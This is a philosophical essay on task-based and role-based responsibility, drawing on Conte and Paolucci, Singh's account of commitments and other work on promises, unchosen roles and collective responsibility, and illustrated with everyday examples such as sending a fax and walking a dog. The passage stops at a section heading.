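Suppose a manager appoints Tom as fire warden for his floor by emailing an address he no longer uses. She gets no error message, assumes he has read the email, and stops thinking about fire drills. She relies on him fully and wrongly believes that he knows it. If a fire breaks out and nobody checks that the floor is empty, whether Tom is responsible to her depends on whether he had an obligation. If the appointment alone gave him the role, he failed at a task he had never heard of. But he had no obligation if a role requires acceptance, and the manager was wrong to think he did.

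Conte and Paolucci's discussion of roles and commitments supports requiring acceptance, since they write of an agent accepting a role and of both sides agreeing on a commitment. The words "role" and "commitment" in the definition probably already imply acceptance, so it doesn't need a separate condition. But this protects Tom only if he had not accepted any role that covered the job. If he had already agreed to be the office's safety officer, and the email added a duty, he would have accepted the role without knowing about the task. The fairest solution would be to treat him like someone who fails to foresee a harm, and ask whether he could easily have learned of the duty, for example from a list on the staff noticeboard.

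The definition also excuses agents it should hold responsible. Suppose John promises to take out the dog, but his mother doesn't believe he will remember. She is not counting upon him, so by the definition he is not responsible for the walk. A manager who sets aside an hour to check her assistant's work is not counting upon the assistant either, because she expects to spend more time on the task. An agent with a bad enough record would never be responsible for anything it promised, because nobody would expect it to keep its word.

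The definition is also circular, because z counts upon x only if z believes that x believes that z counts upon x. Conte and Paolucci's separate definition of task-based accountability avoids this by requiring z to believe instead that x knows z wants the task done. It also omits the expectation of no further cost, so the manager could call her assistant to account. John's mother still could not call him to account, because she would have to believe that he will do what he promised.

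### Commitments as public acts

The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, defends an account of commitments that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. He defines a commitment as a public relation between a debtor, who undertakes something, and a creditor, to whom the debtor undertakes it. It exists within an organisation or other setting that can penalise a debtor who breaks it. He writes it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), so Mary's promise to John would be:

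C(Mary, John, John hands over the page, Mary faxes the page)

When John hands over the page, Mary's commitment becomes unconditional. She discharges it by sending the fax, and violates it if she never does.

Singh uses several cases to separate commitments from states of mind. An airline with a 100-seat plane sells 120 tickets. It has a commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding all of them. Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera just to stop her from buying another one, and Alessia suspects this. Neither believes that Bianca will supply the camera, but the commitment exists and Alessia could file a complaint. A trustworthy friend who promises Singh a ride to the airport and does not turn up has violated his commitment, even if he has a good excuse, such as an emergency.

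These cases also count against including mutual belief in the account, as Falcone and Castelfranchi do for strict delegation. Two agents mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that this is too fragile. If Alessia thinks Bianca has a doubt at the hundredth level, they no longer have a mutual belief, but Bianca still owes her the camera. In a network where messages can arrive late or not at all, agents generally cannot create a mutual belief by sending messages, since each confirmation would need another confirmation.

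On Singh's account, John's public promise commits him to walking the dog even if his mother doubts he will remember. Conte and Paolucci claim that responsibility is objective, and Singh's account fits that claim better than their own definition does, because an outside observer can hear a promise but cannot see what the mother expects. Her expectations still affect how much John may have to repair. If she doubted him and paid a neighbour to look in at noon, she may have prevented damage to the carpet, and John would then owe her only the neighbour's fee.

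Singh's account also mostly keeps the requirement that the responsible agent be willing. A commitment always depends on something the debtor has communicated, either alone or together with what another agent says later. The nurse is committed to giving a dose because she accepted her post and the head of the ward then instructed her to give it. This distinguishes commitments from obligations that nobody agreed to.

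It is less successful at ensuring that the agent is aware, because people can say things without knowing what their words count as. In Singh's example, a stockbroker who quotes a price is only reporting the last trade, while a shop that quotes a price is usually offering to sell. A former broker who quotes a price in a shop could commit himself to a sale by accident. Singh would judge from public facts whether he had broken a commitment, and could consider excuses afterwards. The same approach would improve Conte and Paolucci's definition. Whether x has the task would depend on public acceptance, and how far others may blame x for failing would depend on what it knew or could easily have found out.

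Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about whether the creditor must accept as well. Castelfranchi thinks so, partly because otherwise an agent's threat to harm someone could count as a commitment. Singh replies that a malicious agent can do harm anyway, and that the creditor can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor from it. He also points out that a customer can say nothing about a merchant's offer for days and then buy the goods. The offer was valid all along, which is hard to explain if no commitment existed until the customer accepted.

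If both children say "I'll do it" about the dog and their mother leaves without choosing between them, each has a commitment on Singh's view, provided that the family treats these words as a promise. On Castelfranchi's view, and apparently on Conte and Paolucci's, neither has one yet. Singh's view is more useful to a mother who has to leave quickly, but under it agents can more easily take on tasks by accident.

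Singh also lets a debtor cancel a commitment at will, although the organisation may then penalise the debtor. A merchant who cancels an order because a tsunami destroyed the factory, and refunds the money, may face no penalty, unlike one who cancels because the price has gone up. Conte and Paolucci, by contrast, hold that John remains responsible for the dog if he changes his mind. On both views John may have to answer for backing out, but Singh's makes it easier to distinguish a change of mind that he keeps to himself from one that he announces. The difference matters because, if he phones his mother at once, she may still have time to ask Mary.

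### How far does an accepted task extend?

Mary promised to send the fax, but she and John did not discuss every step. According to Conte and Paolucci, the task includes what people normally understand by sending a fax. Mary has to check that the machine is ready, load the pages and dial the number. She must wait for the printed receipt, check that it shows the right number of pages, and send the fax again if it doesn't. If she leaves without checking and the fax doesn't go through, she has not done her task and must answer for the consequences.

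She does not have to phone the recipient to ask whether the pages are legible. That would be a larger task, and John would have to ask for it explicitly and she would have to agree. She is also not responsible for the damage to John's reputation if the text is full of mistakes, unless she agreed to check it.

Even if John assumed all along that Mary would phone the recipient, that does not make it her task. In this example, Conte and Paolucci determine what Mary owes from the agreement and the normal meaning of its words. This approach is closer to Singh's public commitments than to their own definition, which emphasises what z believes.

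The wording of a request also determines how much freedom Mary has. In closed delegation, the client specifies the act completely and the other agent only carries it out, as when John says "fax these two pages to this number". In open delegation, the client leaves at least part of the plan to the other agent and may specify only a result, as when he says "make sure the client has this by five". Most requests fall between the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that some openness is unavoidable, because even an agent doing a simple act has to monitor and adjust what it does. Clients also delegate openly because they lack local and up-to-date knowledge. For example, John may not know that the line is busy all afternoon.

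Open delegation gives Mary more to answer for. If her task was only to use the fax machine and it doesn't work, she has done what she could once she has tried it. If her task was to get the document to the client by five, she may have to find another way, and then John can ask her why she chose it. Conte and Paolucci say an agent that accepts an open task may have to answer for the effects of such alternative plans as well as those of the original plan.

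An agent can also go beyond its task to be helpful. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this overhelp if Mary sends the fax and also phones the client, and critical help if she achieves the same result in a different way, perhaps by sending a courier. In hypercritical help, she neither does what John asked nor fully achieves the result he wanted, because she is serving an interest of his that he overlooked. For example, she might hold back the bid because she notices that it would ruin him.

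John will often be glad of such help, but it can also harm his plan. The client may accept bids only by fax, or Mary may have no authority to decide which bids go out. If she holds back the bid, she has not done the task she accepted, even if she meant well. When John asks her why, she can give her concern for his interests as a reason.

### Answering for a task

An agent that fails at a task is accountable in much the same way as one that fails to prevent a harm, except that it answers to the agent that gave it the task. If Mary fails to send a fax for John, she owes him an explanation, and perhaps should make amends, because he relied on her. He may also stop giving her such tasks. If she damages the machine while sending the fax, she has primary responsibility for the damage and answers to whoever suffers it.

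Mary is not responsible for what the fax does to the organisation's plan as a whole. If she sends the bid correctly and it turns out that the firm should never have made it, John cannot blame her for that. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe plans that no single agent knows in full, because each contractor sees only its own share and the client does not know how the contractors carry out theirs. Holding one of these contractors responsible for the whole plan would be unfair. Conte and Paolucci make an exception for harm to public interests and breaches of general norms. If the bid was obviously fraudulent, Mary could not defend herself by saying that she only sent it.

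John does not escape responsibility by entrusting the task to Mary. If his boss had asked him for the bid, he still has to answer to the boss when Mary forgets it. In a stronger example from Conte and Paolucci, John is in charge of the fax machine and Mary breaks it. They consider John at least as responsible as Mary, because they hold that agents cannot give up responsibility at will. This principle would have little effect if agents could shed responsibility by passing on a task.

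### Roles that nobody chose

There are good reasons to require an agent to accept a task before it becomes responsible for it. An agent that can refuse can first consider whether it has the time and skill, and can ask for clearer terms. Its agreement also gives the agent entrusting the task a reason to stop looking for alternatives. If acceptance weren't required, a shopkeeper could make her neighbour responsible for salting the pavement just by relying on him to do it.

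But people are also born into roles. A son may owe his ageing parents help, and a citizen may owe her state taxes, although neither chose the role. The philosopher Michael Hardimon defended duties of this kind in "Role Obligations" (1994). He defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines the content of the requirement, and the role itself gives it force. Hardimon thought that what he called the standard view gives a distorted picture of morality. On that view, people acquire role obligations by signing on for a role, and obligations from roles they did not sign on for are doubtful at best.

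A. John Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, a reply first published in 1996, maintains that a version of the standard view is true. He calls the version that Hardimon attacked a very simple voluntarism. On that view, people have only the institutional obligations they freely promised or contracted to perform, and obligations that an institution merely imposes have no moral force.

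Voluntarists can still say that a son should help his parents, either out of gratitude for what they did for him or because anyone should help a person in need. They can hold that his position as a son adds nothing to these reasons. This works well for emergencies. It is less convincing as an explanation of why he, rather than an equally capable neighbour, is ordinarily expected to visit on Sundays, though gratitude may explain part of that too.

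In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Sophia Moreau argues that unchosen roles can create real obligations in different ways. Some roles make a general duty specific. Everyone ought to help others, for example, and a tax system sets each citizen's contribution. Other roles create obligations by giving one person power over another. An army gives a commanding officer information and authority and requires her soldiers to obey her, so they depend on her for their safety. Moreau concludes that the officer has a special duty to protect them.

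Moreau's explanation depends on the position in which the army has put the officer and the soldiers, not on whether the officer has accepted a commission, as most have. It holds even if the army's cause is unjust. An officer who decides that she must stop fighting in an unjust war still cannot simply walk away. She has to lead her soldiers to safety, leave them supplies if she can, and explain her decision to them.

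Moreau thinks there are limits to what institutions can impose. A genuine moral obligation has to be consistent with respect for everyone's life as equally valuable, including the life of the person it binds. She also emphasises how heavy unchosen roles can be, especially for women who care for relatives, and how little say people have over what those roles require. John and Mary could have discussed whether sending the fax included a phone call, but a son usually cannot settle with his parents what being a son includes. Moreau observes that the answer varies between cultures. In Chinese families, for example, the traditional role requires even adult children to obey their parents on important matters.

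Conte and Paolucci's two descriptions lead to different verdicts on such a son. Their definition requires an obligation that comes from a role, and someone who counts on the agent. If being a son carries an obligation, he meets both conditions and is responsible to his parents whether or not he accepted the role. But they say earlier that the agent must be willing, and on that description a son who rejects the role has no task-based responsibility. At most he has the primary responsibility that a capable neighbour would also have, for harm to his parents that he could prevent.

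Some philosophers reserve "obligation" for requirements that people take on voluntarily and call the rest "duties". Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, considers this usage too restrictive and adds that nothing seems to depend on it. Calling the son's requirement a duty would not settle the dispute, because it would leave open whether his parents may hold him to it.

*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (*European Journal of Philosophy*, 2011) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that identifying with a role gives someone a weighty reason to perform its duties, because doing so gives her life meaning and is a form of self-determination. A son who never chose his role may still think of himself as a son and want to be a good one. The argument explains well why he has a reason to visit his parents. But task-based responsibility is about the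 claims people have against each other, and the argument explains less well why the parents would have such a claim against a brother who feels no attachment to the role.

Acceptance is a sensible requirement for the tasks that Conte and Paolucci mostly discuss, such as jobs in a firm or errands between colleagues, because it is easy to ask for and observe. The requirement probably excludes too many responsibilities in families and states. A theory that covers both would have to let some roles bind people without their agreement, and would need a limit like Moreau's on how much those roles can require.

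### Tasks imposed by force

Conte and Paolucci say that an agent cannot be responsible for a task it is "obliged to accomplish". They almost certainly mean a task that z forces on x, because the remark comes under the heading of z's power over x. Taken literally, the remark would rule out task-based responsibility, which always includes an obligation.

Suppose a gang threatens to smash a locksmith's van unless he opens a pharmacy's safe. He owes the gang no apology or compensation if he fails, even if it was counting on him. But if he opens the safe, he may still have primary responsibility for the consequences. Conte and Paolucci compare the effects of doing the task with those of not doing it. If patients go without their medicine, and society considers that worse than a smashed van, the locksmith is responsible for their loss. If the gang had threatened to kill him, he would probably be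 excused, like the bank cashier held at gunpoint.

An agent can be ordered to do a task without being forced into it. *Delegation as a communicative act* distinguishes delegation that can be refused, which is close to a request, from delegation that cannot, which is close to an order. A volunteer soldier cannot refuse to stand guard tonight, but he accepted a role in which others give him orders, so he is responsible for the task. A conscript had no choice about his role. Many employees are in between, because they can refuse a task only by risking their jobs. Conte and Paolucci don't say how much pressure invalidates an acceptance.

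The conscript's case also shows that it matters who is relying on the agent. If he falls asleep on guard, he plausibly owes nothing to the state that forced him to be there. But his comrades went to sleep because he was on watch, and they did not force him to do anything. Conte and Paolucci's rule leaves him with primary responsibility for an attack he could have detected. Singh's account suggests that he may owe his comrades more if he took up his post in front of them and, by the conventions of the camp, told them they could sleep.

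## How does role-assigned responsibility build on power over outcomes?

When Mary promises to send John's fax, he stops looking for anyone else to send it. If she forgets, he loses the contract, a loss she could have prevented. Her promise gave her both the job and power over whether John is harmed, and that kind of power makes an agent responsible in the primary sense.

This is the most plausible way to support the claim by Conte and Paolucci that task-based responsibility grows out of primary responsibility. They don't set out the argument in full, but most of its parts are in their article. If x is the agent, t the task and z the agent that entrusted it, the argument is:

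1. Because z counts upon x to do t, z stops concerning itself with t and gives up other ways of getting it done.
2. If x then fails to do t, z suffers a social harm.
3. x can do t, and so can prevent that harm.
4. An agent that can prevent a social harm has primary responsibility for it.
5. Therefore x has primary responsibility for the harm that z suffers if x fails.

Conte and Paolucci more or less state the first two steps when they discuss "counting upon", and the fourth is their definition of primary responsibility. They don't state the third step or the conclusion. The closest they come is an early remark that natural and role-based responsibility both refer to a specific power of intelligent agents.

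Conte and Paolucci argue that z suffers a harm, even though primary responsibility concerns losses and people usually assign tasks to get something they don't yet have. In their view, if Mary forgets the fax, John not only fails to gain a contract but also loses what he invested in relying on her, including the alternatives he gave up.

But an agent that breaks a promise often owes more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that courts typically award a disappointed party enough money to put it in as good a position as performance would have, rather than just returning it to its position before the contract. Suppose a wholesaler promises a shop goods for €1,000, which the shop could resell for €1,500. The shop spends €100 on advertising and has not yet paid for the goods when the wholesaler fails to deliver. The shop needs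 €100 to return to its earlier position, but €500 to reach the position delivery would have put it in, because it would have been €400 ahead and is now €100 behind.

Conte and Paolucci would include the missing €400, since they count the failure of z's goal among z's losses. But other wholesalers may have had the same goods in stock and could also have saved the shop's profit, and nobody would hold them responsible for losing it. Only one wholesaler had made a promise, so an explanation of why it has to answer for the missing profit must include the promise as well as the power to deliver.

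### Does relying on someone create the obligation?

Even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that x bears both kinds of responsibility at once. To show that task-based responsibility builds on primary responsibility, Conte and Paolucci would have to derive x's obligation to do the task from x's power over what happens to z.

Some philosophers have tried to explain promises in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes theories on which a promise binds because of the expectations it creates. For Judith Jarvis Thomson, a promise is an invitation to rely on the person who makes it, and breaking it is wrong only if the other person suffers a loss. T. M. Scanlon does not require a loss. On his view, if Mary deliberately assures John that she will send a fax, knowing that he wants this assurance, and he reasonably believes her, she wrongs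 him by not sending it.

Conte and Paolucci are closer to Thomson, because they make x accountable for a task only when failure harms z. Suppose the client cancels the contract at noon and Mary, who hasn't heard, forgets the fax at three. John would have wasted his effort anyway, so on their definition Mary isn't accountable. Scanlon's theory better explains why John might still be annoyed with her.

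Theories of this kind face the objection that they are circular. John's obvious reason for trusting Mary is that she has promised and therefore has an obligation. But if his trust creates the obligation, the obligation doesn't exist until he trusts her, so it can't be his reason for doing so. The objection would be especially damaging to Conte and Paolucci, because on their definition z counts upon x only if z already believes that x has an obligation. If counting upon x created the obligation, that belief would be false when z formed it.

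They avoid the circle by saying that the obligation comes from x's role or commitment. This resembles Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a hybrid. On that theory, the social practice of promising gives people a reason to trust a promise, and breaking the promise wrongs the person who trusted it. Similarly, Mary's promise explains why she ought to send the fax, and John's reliance explains what he loses if she doesn't. But then her obligation does not come from her power over his loss.

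Reductionists, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, hold that no separate source of obligation is needed, because what we owe to particular people is always an application of something we owe to people in general. One version appeals to a general obligation to protect the vulnerable. On this version, Mary owes John the fax because he made himself vulnerable to her by counting on her.

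Suppose Anna, who sits at the next desk, notices at four o'clock that Mary has gone home and the page is still in the tray. Anna can now prevent John's loss as easily as Mary could have. She probably ought to send the fax, and if she doesn't, John may ask her why. But he can't complain that she let him down after agreeing to do it. John is equally vulnerable to both women, so his vulnerability can't explain this difference. Both have primary responsibility, but Mary also has a responsibility that comes from her promise.

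### Accepting an impossible task

The argument also assumes that x can do the task. Conte and Paolucci's definition of task-based responsibility doesn't require this, and their definition of task-based accountability requires only that z believe x can do it.

Suppose a courier promises to take a document to an island by Friday. He doesn't know that the ferries have stopped for the winter, and he has no other way to get there. The client believes he can do it and stops looking for anyone else. The courier meets every condition in the definition, so he has task-based responsibility for the delivery. But he never had the power to get the document to the island, so he has no primary responsibility for its failure to arrive. Task-based responsibility for an outcome therefore does not logically entail primary responsibility for it.

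A defender of the entailment could say that the courier never had the task, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. But then the client couldn't complain that the courier broke a commitment, even if the courier knew about the ferries and only wanted the fee.

A better defence is that the courier could have prevented a different harm. He could have checked the timetable or refused the job, and the client might then have hired a pilot. So he has primary responsibility for the harm caused by the client's misplaced reliance on him. Conte and Paolucci allow for this when they say that an agent can be primarily responsible for accepting a task. If no pilot could have reached the island either, the document would have been late anyway, and the courier is responsible only for the time and money the client wasted on him.

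This defence does not cover every case. Suppose the ferries were running when the courier accepted the job, but then a storm nobody had forecast stopped them and cut the telephone lines. He had no reason to refuse the job, and now he can neither deliver the document nor warn the client. He failed at his task without having power over any of the client's loss. Conte and Paolucci would presumably excuse him, as they excuse others who lacked the power to prevent a harm. Still, the client can fairly ask him why the document is late, which it could not ask a stranger.

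Task-based responsibility presupposes primary responsibility only in the normal case. People give tasks to agents they believe are capable, and they are usually right. If they were usually wrong, they would gain nothing by relying on others and would probably stop giving them tasks. This supports a modest version of Conte and Paolucci's claim, namely that the idea of a task makes sense only among agents that generally have power over outcomes.

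Adding ability to the definition of task-based responsibility would tie it more strictly to power over outcomes, as some formal models do by requiring ability before anyone assigns a task. The courier who knew about the ferries would then have no task-based responsibility for the delivery. The client could complain that he accepted the job, but not that he failed to do it.

### How an assignment changes who can prevent what

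Roles often come with new powers. A museum guard, for example, has authority that makes her more responsible for a spoiled painting than the visitors who saw it happen. Conte and Paolucci connect this kind of power with task-based responsibility and say they will examine it later, but they do not return to the guard when they discuss tasks. The connection is probably that the museum gave her its authority so that she could do her job. Accepting the post gave her a task and also increased her primary responsibility, because she could now prevent more harm.

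Power is probably not the only reason to hold the guard more responsible than a visitor. Suppose she is at the far end of the room, and the visitor standing next to the vandal is a professional wrestler. He could have stopped the vandal more easily than she could, but the museum would still question her first, because it was relying on her to watch the room and had not asked the wrestler to do anything.

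Working on a task can also put an agent in a position to cause or prevent new harms. Mary would not have gone near the fax machine without her promise, so she acquired her primary responsibility for breaking the machine along with the task. In another version of the story, she finds the machine already out of order, and John has left. Conte and Paolucci ask, without answering, whether she should look for another machine, post the document or put it aside.

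Her responsibility depends partly on her power over John's loss. If all she promised was to use that machine, she can't keep her promise. But she may be the only person who knows both that the fax has not gone and that John thinks it has, and she can phone him or try the shop next door. If she just puts the page aside, she has primary responsibility for his loss even though her original task was impossible. John's position is different if he knew the machine was broken and left her with the problem, as Conte and Paolucci suggest he might have. He then wasn't counting on her to send the fax from that machine, because he didn't believe she would.

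An assignment also lowers the responsibility of people who did not get the task, such as John's sister in the dog example. Conte and Paolucci don't explain why, and the effect is puzzling in a theory based on power, because the sister can still take the dog out.

One explanation is that she has less reason to foresee the harm. Conte and Paolucci say that an outcome is usually harder to predict when another deliberative agent is involved, and she could reasonably expect John to keep his promise. She loses this excuse if she has evidence that he won't, such as seeing him asleep in the evening while the dog scratches at the door. She can then foresee the stain as well as if her mother had never chosen anyone.

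Another explanation is that dividing up work would be pointless if it did not relieve anyone. The mother chose John to walk the dog so that his sister would be free to answer the telephone. If his sister had to watch him all day, the dog would take up both children's time. This justifies letting her do less even when she sees that something is wrong, so she doesn't have to walk the dog herself if waking John is enough.

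Some assignments reduce other people's power directly. If a hospital allows only the nurse on duty to open the medicine cabinet, her colleagues can't give a missed dose themselves. They can remind her or call a doctor, and their primary responsibility is limited to those actions.

### Answering to the client and to everyone else

In Conte and Paolucci's account, an agent that fails at a task answers to whoever assigned it. The agent also answers to the victims, and more generally to the social group, for harm it causes while doing the task. For example, a roofer answers to the homeowner if his repair leaks, and to the neighbour if he drops a tile on the neighbour's car.

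If the owner cancels the repair, the roofer no longer has to finish it. But the owner can't forgive the damage to the car, because that claim belongs to the neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes H. L. A. Hart's view that a promise gives the person who receives it temporary authority over the other's will in some specific matter. The neighbour has no such authority. He can demand that the roofer take care, but he can't demand the replacement of a particular tile. The owner's authority is another part of task-based responsibility that does not come from the roofer's power over outcomes.

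The distinction leaves out people who did not assign a task but suffer when the agent fails to do it. Suppose a port authority employs a lighthouse keeper, who falls asleep and lets the lamp go out, and a ship runs aground, injuring its sailors. For harm caused by an undone task, Conte and Paolucci mention only the agent's responsibility to whoever assigned it, here the port authority. But under their definition of primary responsibility, the keeper is also responsible to the sailors because he could have prevented the wreck, and the port authority can't release him from that responsibility.

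### When a task conflicts with preventing a harm

Suppose John is about to leave with the dog when he notices suspicious men in front of the house. If he leaves, his young sister will be alone. Conte and Paolucci say he will certainly stay. He is probably not accountable for what the dog then does, but he would be accountable for a burglary if he left.

Under their rule, an agent that can prevent only one of two harms is accountable for allowing the other only if the other is worse. Agents therefore may, and sometimes should, break a commitment in order to prevent a worse harm.

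The rule must account for uncertainty, because the men may only be waiting for a bus. If only actual results counted, John would be responsible for the damage to the carpet whenever the men turned out to be harmless. It would be fairer to compare the harms he could foresee. Suppose the dog is certain to cause €500 of damage, and there is a one in ten chance of a burglary costing €20,000. The expected cost of the burglary is €2,000, so he should stay even without counting the danger to his sister. Conte and Paolucci don't discuss such calculations, but the calculations fit their emphasis on foresight.

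The rule also applies only when the agent has to choose. If the house has a back garden, John can let the dog out there and stay with his sister, so he would have no excuse for letting the dog soil the carpet.

The same reasoning applies to the Nazi officer, whose higher responsibility required him to break his commitment to the army. In Conte and Paolucci's view, he may also be responsible for accepting that commitment.

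On this reasoning, the army had a claim on the officer, but the victims' lives outweighed it. One could object that the army had no claim at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the commandant of a Nazi concentration camp, whose role seemed to include killing as many Jews as possible. The people around him expected this, but an expectation doesn't necessarily give anyone a moral reason to act.

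The difference matters because, if the army's claim has weight, the officer's case for obeying strengthens as the army has more to lose, and a large enough military loss could in principle justify the killings. If the claim has no weight, no such loss could justify them. Conte and Paolucci could accept that it has no weight by saying that neither a role nor a promise creates an obligation to do something gravely wrong, but they would still have to say which tasks are that wrong.

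Close cases raise a different problem. Suppose that John will lose €10,000 if Mary doesn't send the fax, but just before the deadline she could instead save a stranger from losing €10,500. If money is the measure, the rule requires her to help the stranger, and she owes John nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would disagree because they don't think slightly better results justify breaking a promise. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, attribute a similar view to many deontologists, philosophers who deny that the best results always determine the right act.

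Pointing to the further harms of a broken promise, such as disappointed hopes and damage to a useful practice, does not remove the difficulty, because the example could include them in John's €10,000. Conte and Paolucci have a better reply, because they compare harms by what society prefers and not by adding up money. A society may consider a broken promise worse than a slightly larger loss to a stranger. This makes the rule compatible with ordinary judgement but less useful, because the ranking of harms must already settle when a promise should give way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that no general rule for weighing such duties exists.

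### Whose ranking of harms counts?

Conte and Paolucci acknowledge in a note that harms can be hard to compare. They describe a physician who refuses to perform infibulation on a young Muslim patient. Infibulation is a severe form of female genital cutting that narrows the vaginal opening. The physician is committed to protecting his patients' health and physical integrity, but if he refuses, someone else may perform the operation outside a medical institution and severely injure the child. They ask whether he would be responsible for those injuries, and say only that the answer is not easy.

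If he can foresee the injuries and could prevent them by operating, he has primary responsibility for them under the definition, even if someone else would cause them. If the only alternative to his operating is a more dangerous operation by someone else, the worse-harm rule requires him to operate. He would then have to cut the child himself, breaking his commitment to protect her body.

Many people would reject this conclusion even if they agreed that the operation outside the hospital is worse. They would say that a physician must not mutilate a child, whatever someone else will do if he refuses. McNaughton and Rawling mention such constraints, including those against torturing or unjustly killing anyone. The worse-harm rule can't include them, because it compares outcomes without considering who brings them about. A physician who refuses may still have to use his other powers to protect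 the child, such as by talking to her parents or alerting the authorities.

People may also disagree about the ranking itself. The parents may believe that leaving their daughter uncut would ruin her standing in their community, while the physician's colleagues consider any such operation a serious injury. Conte and Paolucci say that accountability depends on the preferences of the social group, but the physician and the parents may belong to groups with different preferences.

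Responsibility can depend on a socially accepted ranking of harms and still be objective in Conte and Paolucci's sense, meaning that an outside observer can assess it. A football referee can judge objectively whether a player is offside, although people invented the offside rule and could change it. But responsibility is not objective in the stronger sense that all well-informed observers must agree about it. Two observers could agree about everything the physician knew and could have done, and still reach different verdicts because they rank the harms differently.

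The officer's case requires something closer to the stronger sense. If the ranking his army or government accepts were decisive, it might excuse him. Conte and Paolucci therefore judge him by what they call a universally desirable order of preference. But when they discuss whether a woman should tell her friend about a husband's affair, they leave the ranking to the local social group. They don't explain when a group's own ranking is enough.

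Their note on socially relevant harms suggests an answer, because it refers to the group that includes both the victim and the harmer. If the same group supplies the ranking, the army's preferences can't excuse the officer, because his victims did not belong to the army. The group would have to be wide enough to include them, which helps justify the appeal to the law of nations. In the physician's case, the ranking would have to come from the wider society that includes him, the parents and the child, rather than from his profession or the parents' community alone.

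This is an improvement, but belonging to a group does not guarantee a say in how it ranks harms. A slave and a slave owner live in the same society, and that society may treat an injury to the slave as less serious than a loss to the owner. An observer who applied that society's ranking correctly could conclude that the owner had nothing to answer for.

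## How is responsibility divided when several agents could act?

According to Conte and Paolucci, several agents share responsibility for a social harm when each has the power to reduce it, each can use that power independently of the others, and the harm gets smaller as more of them act. They use the example of shoppers at a market stall where the shirts are so cheap that children probably made them. One shopper who refuses to buy cannot end child labour, but she can slightly reduce the demand for it without anyone else's help. Drivers in a traffic jam also share responsibility, because each adds to the jam and could have done something about it alone.

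Collective responsibility concerns a task that a group must carry out together. For example, John asks his colleagues to send a fax, and Mary and Ron both say they will take care of it, without yet knowing which of them will. Only one of them needs to send it, but John holds both responsible. They therefore have to take each other into account, because if each assumes that the other is sending the fax, no one will send it. If Mary wants to stay at home that day, she ought to call Ron and ask him to do it.

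These definitions extend the distinction between primary and task-based responsibility to groups, although Conte and Paolucci don't present them that way. The shoppers are responsible because of what each could prevent, while Mary and Ron are responsible because they accepted a task and John is counting on them.

### Does one shopper make a difference?

Conte and Paolucci concede that the result in cases like the traffic jam is noticeable only if everybody contributes. A shopper could use this as an excuse. Suppose the factory makes shirts in batches of 1,000. If she refuses to buy a shirt, the number of batches will almost certainly stay the same, so she seems to have no power to reduce the harm and therefore no share in the responsibility.

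But if the factory cancels a batch whenever 1,000 shirts go unsold, somebody's refusal to buy must trigger the cancellation. If she has no idea how close sales are to that point, her refusal has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 1,000 shirts from being made. On average she prevents one shirt, just as she would if the factory made them one at a time. The excuse works only if she has good reason to believe that sales are nowhere near the point where the factory would cut production.

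In their other main example, passengers who watch a murder or a rape without intervening also share responsibility for it. But a single passenger may be able to stop the attack by pulling the alarm, and a second pull adds nothing. Each passenger may therefore control all of the harm, unlike the shoppers, who each control a small part.

### A task that belongs to two people

When a group has an obligation, it can be unclear who has to act. Suppose Mary and Ron belong to a group that has to send a fax. If the obligation falls on at least one member, Mary and Ron can each assume that it falls on the other. If it falls on every member, both have to send the fax. Conte and Paolucci suggest that every member ought to want the task done, although only some need to do it.

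Wanting the task done is not enough, because Ron could sincerely want the fax sent and still do nothing about it. The account also requires the members to have a plan for choosing someone who can do the task and getting that person and the others to agree. Afterwards, they must check that the task is complete and free of errors, and if the chosen person has failed, the others must step in. So even after Mary agrees to send the fax, Ron still has to find out whether she sent it.

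In another of their examples, taken from earlier work on multi-agent systems, a mother asks her two children to clean their rooms. If either room is still messy when she returns, she will hold both children responsible, no matter whose room it is. A child who has tidied only her own room hasn't done her part, because she is also responsible for the other room.

Philosophers often use "collective responsibility" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), the term usually refers to causing a harm and deserving blame for it, without attributing either to particular individuals. Conte and Paolucci's version is narrower because it requires a task, somebody who counts on the group to do it, and members who all share the goal of getting it done.

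### Who answers for a group's failure?

If the fax is never sent and John loses €3,000, he can demand an explanation and compensation from Mary and Ron jointly. They then decide how to divide the payment. Each might pay €1,500, or Mary might pay everything because she had told Ron she would send the fax. Conte and Paolucci call this collective accountability, in which the group as a whole faces the consequences and distributes them by its own criteria.

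Collective action has been described as a "double filter" because it hides both how the members divided the task and how they divide the consequences of failure. Suppose Ron and Mary promise John that they will send a fax, and it never arrives. John knows only that they both promised and that no fax came. Ron may say that Mary had agreed to send it, while Mary may say that Ron had agreed to check, and both could be telling the truth.

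Outsiders can sometimes tell which member of a group is effectively responsible, although Conte and Paolucci conclude that they can't. If Mary and Ron made their agreement by email, John could ask to see it. Private agreements and missing records make it hard to tell who is responsible, so anyone who assigns a task to a group can reduce the problem by asking in advance which member will be responsible. But if John does this, he turns a collective task into an individual one and loses the benefit of having two people who will stand in for each other.

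The arrangement also depends on the group's cooperation. If Mary and Ron blame each other and neither pays, John needs a way to make one of them pay. Many legal systems let the victim claim the whole sum from any one of those liable, who then has to recover the others' shares. This protects John, but Ron may bear the whole cost if Mary has no money.

It may also be unfair to make every member answer. Suppose Ron called Mary at noon, offered to send the fax himself, and called again at four, when she told him falsely that she had sent it. He did everything the plan required of him. In a note, Conte and Paolucci mention the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that some members of a group may bear no responsibility even though the group does. That would let Ron defend himself to Mary when they divide the cost, and perhaps to John as well. (Some formal models examine the more extreme case in which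 no member is responsible.)

### Do more agents mean smaller shares?

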